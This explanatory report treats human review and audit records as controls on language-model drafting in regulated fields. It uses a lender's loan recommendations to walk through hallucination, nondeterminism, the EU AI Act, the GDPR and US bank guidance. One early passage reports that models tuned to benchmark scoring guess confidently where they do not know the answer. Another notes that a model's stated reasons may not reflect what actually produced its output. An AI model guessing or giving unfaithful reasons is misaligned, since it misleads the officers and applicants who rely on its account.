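# Human review and documentation of language model outputs as a control for regulatory and explainability risk

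## What human review and documentation are meant to control

Banks, insurers, hospitals, law firms and public agencies use large language models to draft documents and recommend decisions. The text these models generate reads well whether or not it is right, and nobody can fully trace how a model produced a particular output. Many organisations in regulated fields therefore add a control, in which a person checks the output and the organisation keeps a record of both the output and the check. The check is meant to stop wrong outputs from doing harm, and the record is meant to let the organisation show a regulator, a court or a customer what it did and why.

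Suppose a lender receives 2,000 loan applications a week. For each one, a language model reads the application form, bank statements, proof of income and credit report, then writes a summary and drafts a recommendation to approve or refuse the loan, with reasons. A loan officer reads the draft and signs the decision. The company that developed the model is its *provider*, and the lender, which uses the model in its own work, is the *deployer*. A refusal, or an offer on worse terms, is an *adverse decision*.

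Firms are close to using language models to draft recommendations on household loans. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) reports that participants from banks, insurers and technology firms at an April 2026 roundtable named corporate credit risk memoranda among the high-value uses of AI. Drafting a memo on a company is similar to drafting a recommendation on a household loan, though the loan recommendation affects an individual.

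### Why the output can be wrong

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities come from pretraining, in which the developer fits the model to an enormous body of text, and post-training, in which the developer adjusts it toward useful answers. To produce an answer, the software around the model picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. This basic loop does not check a sentence against the facts before outputting it.

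Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to statistics. Split all the plausible statements on some subject into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Any language model can double as a sorter of the two: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Then test the sorter on a mixture that is half true statements and half random errors, and call its failure rate err_sort. The rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies

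err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after pretraining. So a model that sorts true from false badly must also generate falsehoods.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so the sorter fails on those missing from the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

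Post-training could teach the model to output "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more on average than a blank. Developers who tune for such scores get models that guess when they don't know the answer. In May 2025, the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

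Where a reviewer must look to catch an error depends on what the output contradicts. An output can contradict the prompt itself, as when DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials, counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. It can also contradict facts about the outside world. A loan officer can catch a misread bank statement by opening the statement, but needs sources outside the file to catch a false remark about the applicant's employer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also distinguishes between a model that lacks a fact and a model that has it but fails to apply it under the constraints in the prompt. The lender is probably more exposed to the second kind of failure, since the file supplies most of the facts.

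### Why the same input can give different outputs

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, notes that a language model's output can vary for the same input because the model picks tokens by probability. It attributes some hallucinations to selecting an unlikely token. If Kalai and colleagues are right, chance can't be the only cause, because a model can also assign substantial probability to wrong answers, and running the file again doesn't fix that problem.

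A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. Answers to the same request can differ even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked an open model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, using the same request each time, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

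The cause is that computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling at that moment. When He fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched, but a separate test run took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter. In models that reason step by step, a tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

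A lender that keeps only the application file therefore can't count on regenerating last month's draft. It has to store the draft.

### Why people call the model a black box

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defines a black box as a system whose internal reasoning is difficult to inspect or explain. For a lender, the term has a narrower practical meaning, which is a model whose route from input to output nobody can explain in terms a person can check. An old-fashioned scoring formula multiplies income, debt and payment history by fixed weights and adds the results, so anyone with the formula can see what each factor contributed. A language model has billions of parameters that interact in non-linear ways, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute the output of such a model to particular combinations of inputs. Publishing the parameters does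 not solve this. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have partly traced the intermediate steps between one prompt and one response, but that falls far short of explaining the outputs for 2,000 loan files a week.

The lender's model does write out reasons, but these are also generated text. They may not be a *faithful explanation*, which names the factors that actually produced the output rather than just sounding plausible.

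### Two risks

*Regulatory risk* is the risk of breaching a duty or of being unable to show compliance. A lender can treat every applicant correctly and still be in trouble if it has no evidence of this two years later.

*Explainability risk* is the risk of being unable to say why an output or a decision came about. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there, but the US standards body NIST uses the two words nearly the other way round. Under either usage, the lender cannot give an applicant a full and honest answer about why a decision was made, because no employee can describe every part of the process.

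Regulatory risk and explainability risk overlap where the law requires firms to give reasons, but a firm can also face one without the other. A lender that refuses everyone above a certain age can break the law with a rule that is easy to explain. It can also be unable to explain an internal summary that no law requires it to explain. That inability is still a problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA that firms cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. They also cite international insurance supervisors, who worry that underpriced risks will go undetected. Buying a model from a third party makes its outputs harder to explain. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties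 had supplied the models.

### Two uses

When a model drafts a document such as a report, court filing or audit paper, a professional signs it, and the duties attach mainly to the document. Its statements must be true and its sources must exist. The reader rarely needs to know why the model produced a given sentence, and a reviewer with access to the sources can usually settle whether the sentence is right. *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025) reports 2024 interviews with 24 experienced professionals in law, healthcare and other fields, who treated every output as an unverified draft. One analyst complained that this only added to the "auditing" workload. The sample is small and the accounts are self-reported, but the added work is a real problem, since a full check can use up the time that the draft saved.

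In other cases the output feeds a decision about a person, such as a loan, a job or a benefit. Depending on the country and sector, the law may require the organisation to give that person reasons, let them object, and not discriminate against them. Accurate sentences are then not enough, because a summary can contain only true statements and still leave out the letter in which a loan applicant explains last year's missed payments.

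The lender's draft falls under both uses, and the boundary between them is easy to misjudge. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system that only recommends has already selected which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them before anyone reads the result. Police in Durham, England, made the final decision on whom to send to a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they frequently followed an algorithm's risk score. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to treat the system as if it were deciding on its own.

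### What kind of control a review is

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces this definition and the standard's caution that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. GAO's *The Green Book*, the internal-control standard for US federal agencies, includes efficient operations and reliable reporting, as well as compliance, among the reasons to have controls.

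The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) sorts controls by when they act. Preventive controls stop a problem before it starts, detective controls find it after it occurs, and corrective controls fix it and deal with its cause. For example, when an agency buys goods, a supervisor approves the purchase beforehand (preventive), accounting staff then compare the order, the invoice and the delivery record (detective), and they act on any mismatch (corrective).

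Review of a model's output can be any of these, depending on its timing and on which event one counts as the problem.

*Human-in-the-loop review* means that a person checks an output, and can change or reject it, before it takes effect. It is a preventive control for the applicant, because it stops a wrong refusal from being sent, but only a detective control for the model, because the error is already in the draft. The reviewer's decision to change or reject the output is an *override*, which corrects only one file. The same mistake will recur unless somebody studies the overrides and changes the instructions or the model. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, note that some people use "human in the loop" more loosely for supervision of a model's training, which does not include checking the outputs for individual loan applicants.

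*Sampling review* is a detective control in which a person checks a selection of outputs, usually after the organisation has used them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a defined sample rate, such as 10%, and a mix of favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At 10%, the lender would check 200 files a week. This would give it some idea of how often the model errs, but would not individually protect the applicants in the other 1,800 files.

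Review on appeal starts when the affected person objects to a decision, so it can correct an error for that person but not prevent it. Under EU rules for large online platforms, software may make the first decision to remove a post, and qualified staff review that decision on appeal. Verfassungsblog (2025) raises the question of whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Appeals also give a skewed picture of errors, because people contest refusals but hardly ever appeal against a loan they should not have been given.

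Two rates measure how well any of these reviews works. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the *residual error rate* is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review. If a share e of the drafts is wrong and officers catch and correct a share d of those, the residual error rate is e × (1 − d), plus the share of all drafts that were correct until officers introduced errors. The lender can estimate d with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that it places among real outputs. It should not assume that d is high, because officers may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

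A low model error rate matters as much as a high rate of detection by reviewers. EDPS calls human oversight an important control but no "silver bullet", and holds that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm should stay out of production until its owner has dealt with the risks. Someone other than the loan officers who review the outputs has to judge whether the review works. The New Jersey comptroller assigns that job to internal audit, which evaluates controls but does not perform them.

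### What review, documentation and records can each establish

The lender reviews outputs, keeps process documentation that describes how the work should run, and keeps an *explainability record*, which is the material it stores so that it can later explain an output or a decision. The main part of that record is an *audit trail*, which lists the model version, input, output, reviewer and action in time order so that someone can reconstruct the decision.

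| Instrument | At the lender | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | An officer compares the draft with the file and signs | Whether this draft agrees with this file | Why the model produced the draft |
| Process documentation | Written rules on who reviews, with what training, time and authority | How the lender meant the work to run on a given date | Whether anyone followed the rules on a given file |
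| Explainability record | The stored file, draft, model version, officer's changes and officer's grounds | What the officer had available, did, and gave as grounds | What happened inside the model, and whether the stated grounds were the real ones |

How much review and documentation help depends on whether the lender has to explain the model's output or its own decision. If an officer refuses a loan because the bank statements show an income below the lender's published minimum, the record supports that explanation and nobody has to examine the model. If the officer refuses because the model's draft recommended it, the record can look identical, but the true explanation includes how the model produced that recommendation, which the record doesn't show.

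Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let financial firms use some high-performing models that fall short of explainability standards, if safeguards such as human oversight, stability testing and monitoring make up for the shortfall. They would allow this only when the shortfall is limited. That limit is sensible because reviewing a model's decisions doesn't reveal how it reaches them. An officer can judge whether a refusal is justified on the file at hand. But if the model is slightly harsher on applicants from one district, each refusal may look defensible on its own, and an officer who reads one file at a time cannot see the pattern.

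## Working out which duties apply

No single law governs the checking of language model output. Duties attach to what an organisation does with a model. A lender that uses one model both to tidy up internal memos and to recommend refusing mortgages has few duties for the memos and many for the mortgages. It has to draw up its list use by use, and four questions get it most of the way:

1. Whom does the output affect? Much of the law on credit and personal data protects people, and often does not apply when the borrower is a company.
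2. What does the output feed into, a document or a decision about a person?
3. Which sector rules apply? A bank, a medicines factory and a brokerage firm answer to different supervisors, who differ on how far they would let a language model go.
4. Is the organisation the provider, the deployer or both? Broadly, the provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has to put capable people in charge of overseeing it.

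The lender should also note whether each text on the list is law or guidance. Guidance does not bind a firm as a statute does, but it shows what an inspector is likely to look for.

For the loan model, the first three questions are easy to answer, but the fourth is harder. The output affects individual applicants and feeds into the lending decision, and the sector is consumer credit.

### Provider, deployer or both

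Under the EU AI Act, a lender that buys a finished loan-review product is only its deployer. Many firms instead take a general-purpose model, write their own instructions for it and connect it to their own files. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the Act as amended in July 2026, gives the relevant definitions. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". A lender that builds its own loan reviewer on someone else's model is therefore probably both provider and deployer of that system.

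The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also remind deployers that anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations.

The lender should also read the vendor's terms of service and sales material before it signs, because they affect how much of the provider's work it will have to do itself. If a vendor presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system itself as high-risk. Forbidding credit decisions in the terms of service does not help a vendor whose sales material promotes them.

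### When a use is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and its heaviest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet requirements on documentation, logging, accuracy and human oversight.

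Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) or establishing their credit score. A model that recommends whether to lend to a household falls within it. The Commission's draft is surprisingly detailed about the edges:

- A system that assesses only companies is outside, even when it also checks the owner who backs the company's loan.
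- Mortgages, ordinary loans and credit card limits count as essential services. Premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel do not. A system that handles both kinds is high-risk.
- A tool whose main purpose is to detect fraud, such as forged bank statements, is outside, even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment.
- A tool that only sets the price of a loan is outside, but one that combines pricing with a creditworthiness assessment is inside.

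According to the European Commission, a loan officer's signature does not take the system out of the high-risk class. Only the system's intended purpose determines whether it belongs on the high-risk list, and a person's involvement does not change that purpose. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so adding that oversight cannot exempt them.

### Why drafting for a person is not always exempt

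Article 6(3) does offer a way out for systems that appear in Annex III but do little harm, typically because they do not materially influence the decision. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting an applicant's documents into fixed folders qualifies, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that is already a judgement.
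- It improves the result of a completed human activity. If an officer has decided and written up the reasons, a model may clarify the wording or flag contradictions. A model that proposes a substantially different outcome is no longer improving the officer's work.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them. The lender could use such a tool to find a branch that has started refusing more applicants, but the tool must not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
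- It performs a preparatory task. Looking up the lending rules that apply to a type of loan would qualify, since this provides general information and does not evaluate the applicant.

The lender's model fails all four. It writes its recommendation before the officer has decided anything, so there is no completed human work to improve. The recommendation isn't preparatory either, even though an officer reads it and makes the decision. In the Commission's view, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a decisive role in the decision. General background information for the officer could count as preparatory, but not a recommendation such as "refuse, because income is unstable".

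The case is closer if the lender drops the recommendation and keeps only the summary. The Commission gives the example of a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It considers the tool exempt because the tool only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption therefore depends on the official opening the reports, since an accurate summary can still leave out a decisive fact.

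An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. A loan summary that lists six salary payments might not count as profiling, but one that describes the applicant as a dependable payer probably would.

The lender also cannot avoid the rules by having one tool write the summary and another the recommendation, because the Commission would assess connected tools as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission also wants all four conditions read narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider that still relies on one of them must document its assessment before the system goes into use, and must register the system.

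### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Most of the requirements apply to the provider. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system complies with the Act. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The documentation describes the system in general and contains nothing about why a particular applicant was refused a loan.

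Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs should help the provider and deployer notice risky situations and monitor how the system is working.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, a way to collect and interpret the logs. The system must also be transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable". This wording seems to allow a model that nobody can fully trace, as long as the deployer learns enough to use it properly.

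Article 14 deals with human oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

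- (a) *Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation.* If the model tends to misread scanned payslips, the loan officers have to know this, and they need some way of noticing when it starts to misread other things.
- (b) *Remain aware of automation bias.* The Act singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which is exactly what the lender's model does.
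- (c) *Interpret the output correctly.* If a draft rates an applicant as "moderate risk", the officer has to know what the phrase means and what it leaves out.
- (d) *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation.* Software that lets an officer approve a draft but not reject it would fail here.
- (e) *Intervene, or stop the system safely.* The Act mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure. At the lender, stopping could mean switching off the drafts and sending all new applications to officers for a full manual assessment.

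Item (b) offers limited protection, because an officer can know about automation bias and still approve a wrong draft, and Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. Article 15 requires the provider to declare how accurate the system is, but the officer and the system together may do better or worse than that figure. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by features such as their faces. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A lender has no such rule. It could meet all five items and still employ officers who miss most errors, although a supervisor could then object that nobody was overseeing the system "effectively", as Article 14(1) requires.

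Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The lender must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* quotes from Article 26(2). Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook, and an officer who needs a manager's permission for every override hardly has it. The lender must also monitor the system, suspend its use and alert the provider if it appears dangerous, keep the logs it controls, and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on their loans. Article 27 also requires the lender to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it to evaluate creditworthiness.

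### When the duties start, and what guidance exists

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply to Annex III uses such as credit from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A lender that starts in 2026 may benefit from this rule, but planning around it would be unwise because vendors often replace their models, and a new model behind the same loan reviewer could count as a substantial modification. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

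Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but it now requires them only to take measures to support its development. The duty already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk, so the lender needs some training for its officers now. Existing law on personal data still applies, including Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

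The Commission's guidelines on classification are still a draft, dated May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy sensibly advises firms that classify their systems differently from the Commission to keep a written argument on file, since national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading.

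The classification guidelines do not explain how to satisfy Article 14. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, and a provider that follows one can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. These standards are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for moving the dates. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. A lender can use it to design its review, but it doesn't have the legal weight of a harmonised standard.

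### US banks after SR 26-2

For fifteen years, US banks organised the testing and oversight of their models around SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same guidance.

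The new guidance does not cover language models. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

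When a bank uses a language model to read a credit report, SR 26-2 can cover the conventional statistical model that produced the credit score in the report, but it does not cover the language model that turns that score into a recommendation.

Other requirements still apply to the excluded language model. *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the vendor Roval AI, points out that under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The statutes also still apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and entitles a refused applicant to the reasons, whatever software the lender used. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, the OCC supported banks' use of AI in a May 2026 report, provided they manage the risk safely and soundly and comply with applicable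 law, and listed lack of explainability among the challenges.

In April the three agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not done so by early December. On 4 November the OCC instead issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin with a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" here is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence and does not imply a system smarter than people.

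The framework explicitly covers credit decisions and is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, so it fills part of the gap that SR 26-2 left. Its sixteen components include human-in-the-loop controls, testing, documentation and internal audit. But it is a resource for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it and that it creates no new regulatory expectations.

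The framework differs sharply from the Commission's draft on whether human review can lower a use's risk class. The OCC (2026) accepts that a bank may classify the risk of a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight. How advanced the technology is matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. An American bank could therefore put its loan model in a lower risk class because an officer reviews each draft, while in the EU the same review would leave the class unchanged. The Commission's position seems safer, because a bank that counts on review to lower the risk assumes that the review works.

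A bank should prepare for questions about AI even where no rule applies. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, in The Financial Express, cites unnamed sources who said the regulators were not yet being prescriptive in June and mainly wanted to understand what banks were doing. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

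### Two other sectors

Medicines manufacturers in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to ensure that every batch of a drug is safe and of consistent quality. In July 2025 European regulators proposed Annex 22, the first part of the EU's GMP guide to deal specifically with AI. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, even if a person reviews the outputs. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft allowed language models for non-critical uses, with qualified staff responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

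GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and preferred an approach based on how critical each use is. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to reconsider, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* announced a two-day workshop on the subject for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, cites an EMA work plan with a target of sending a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. In October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still treated the annex as a consultation draft.

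A manufacturer therefore cannot yet know whether the final annex will keep the limit on language models. Until the annex is final, the manufacturer's guidance is the older Annex 11 on computerised systems, which regulators last substantially updated in 2011. Both annexes are part of the GMP guide, and IntuitionLabs stresses that the binding obligations come from the EU legislation behind the guide.

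US brokerage firms face no special limit on language models, but existing rules bind them whatever technology they use. FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for these firms, reminded them of this in its June 2024 Regulatory Notice 24-09 on generative AI. The notice created no new requirements. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Rule 2210 generally requires a registered principal, a qualified supervisor at the firm, to approve material for retail investors before the firm uses it. This requirement applies to an investment leaflet drafted by a language model just as it does to one written by a junior employee.

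### The lender's list

The table applies the four questions to the loan model, for a lender in the EU and for one in the United States.

| Rule | Does it apply to the loan model? | What the lender has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | Yes. The model evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, and its recommendation rules out the exemptions | Write down the classification and the reasons for it | Binding law, from 2 December 2027; the Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft |
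| AI Act, Articles 11 to 14 | Yes. These are the vendor's duties for a finished product, and probably the lender's own if it builds the system on a general-purpose model | Obtain or produce the technical documentation, logging, instructions and oversight measures | Binding law, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, as deployer | Appoint competent, trained officers with authority to override; monitor the system; keep logs; inform applicants | Binding law, from 2 December 2027 |
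| AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, whatever the risk class | Support AI literacy among the officers | Binding law, now |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the officer's part in the decision is not real | Make sure that the officer actually decides | Binding law, now |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, for a US lender | Avoid discrimination and give reasons for refusals | Binding law, now |
| SR 26-2 | No, though it can cover a conventional scoring model that feeds the file | Set controls for the language model through its own risk management | Guidance |
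| OCC examiner framework | Yes, if the lender is a national bank | Nothing compulsory, but be ready for questions about purpose, risk, human review and records | Guidance for examiners |

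## Showing that human involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so it covers the lender's model only if the loan officer has no real part in the decision. The UK and California rules make roughly the same distinction. Under all three, if a person really makes the decision, the rules on automated decisions don't apply, and the lender avoids the notices, appeals and other duties they impose. Colorado's new law depends on whether the model's output influenced the decision, though evidence of a real review can exempt a lender from that law too.

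This gives organisations a reason to claim more human involvement than they have. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers thought their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed a person was meaningfully involved. The evidence showed that in practice they were letting the tools decide. The employers seem to have been sincere, so a firm's own description of its review is weak evidence even when nobody is trying to mislead.

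A real review also takes much more staff time than a signature. Reviewing the lender's 2,000 weekly applications at two minutes a file takes about 67 hours, which two full-time officers can manage. At twenty minutes a file, it takes 667 hours, or about seventeen officers.

### When a decision is "solely" automated in the EU

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they never object.

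The exceptions are solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person who checks the output needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A signature alone is therefore not enough to take a decision outside the article, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

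Uber closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud that its software had flagged, and argued in court that a specialist team had looked at the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted that argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's intervention was much more than a symbolic act. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Court of Appeal also treated deductions that software made from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

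The Uber ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but it is a useful warning about evidence. Uber could name its review team but lacked convincing evidence of what the team had contributed to each decision. A lender that can produce only a reviewer's signature and job title would be in much the same position.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) applies to an earlier stage, when a company produces the score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan.

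The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

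This matters to the lender first because the credit report in each loan file may contain such a score. It may also matter for the model. If a vendor runs the loan reviewer and sends finished recommendations that officers nearly always follow, an applicant could argue that the vendor has already made the decision. SCHUFA concerned a numerical probability, so the argument is untested for a recommendation written in prose. But "refuse" is closer to a decision than a number is, and it would be odd if the vendor avoided the rule by putting the result into words.

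The judgment does not define "draws strongly". High agreement between officers and the model suggests strong reliance but does not prove it. If 95% of the drafts are right, a careful officer will agree with about 95% of them, so the agreement rate alone is a poor way to tell that officer from one who approves drafts without opening the file.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 from a prohibition into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change Article 22. A lender should check the proposal's status before relying on the contract exception. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so the quality of the officer's involvement would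 matter under either version.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since February 2026.

Article 22A states that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making) sets out three conditions for the rules to apply: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no person is meaningfully involved. The ICO interprets "decision" broadly to include conclusions that influence later actions, so a lender should not assume that only the signed refusal letter counts as a decision.

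The consequences are milder than in the EU. UK law now generally allows solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The lender has to tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data needs explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. This rule is awkward for a lender whose model drafts recommendations from bank statements, because the statements can show payments to a clinic, a church or a union even if the lender never asked about them.

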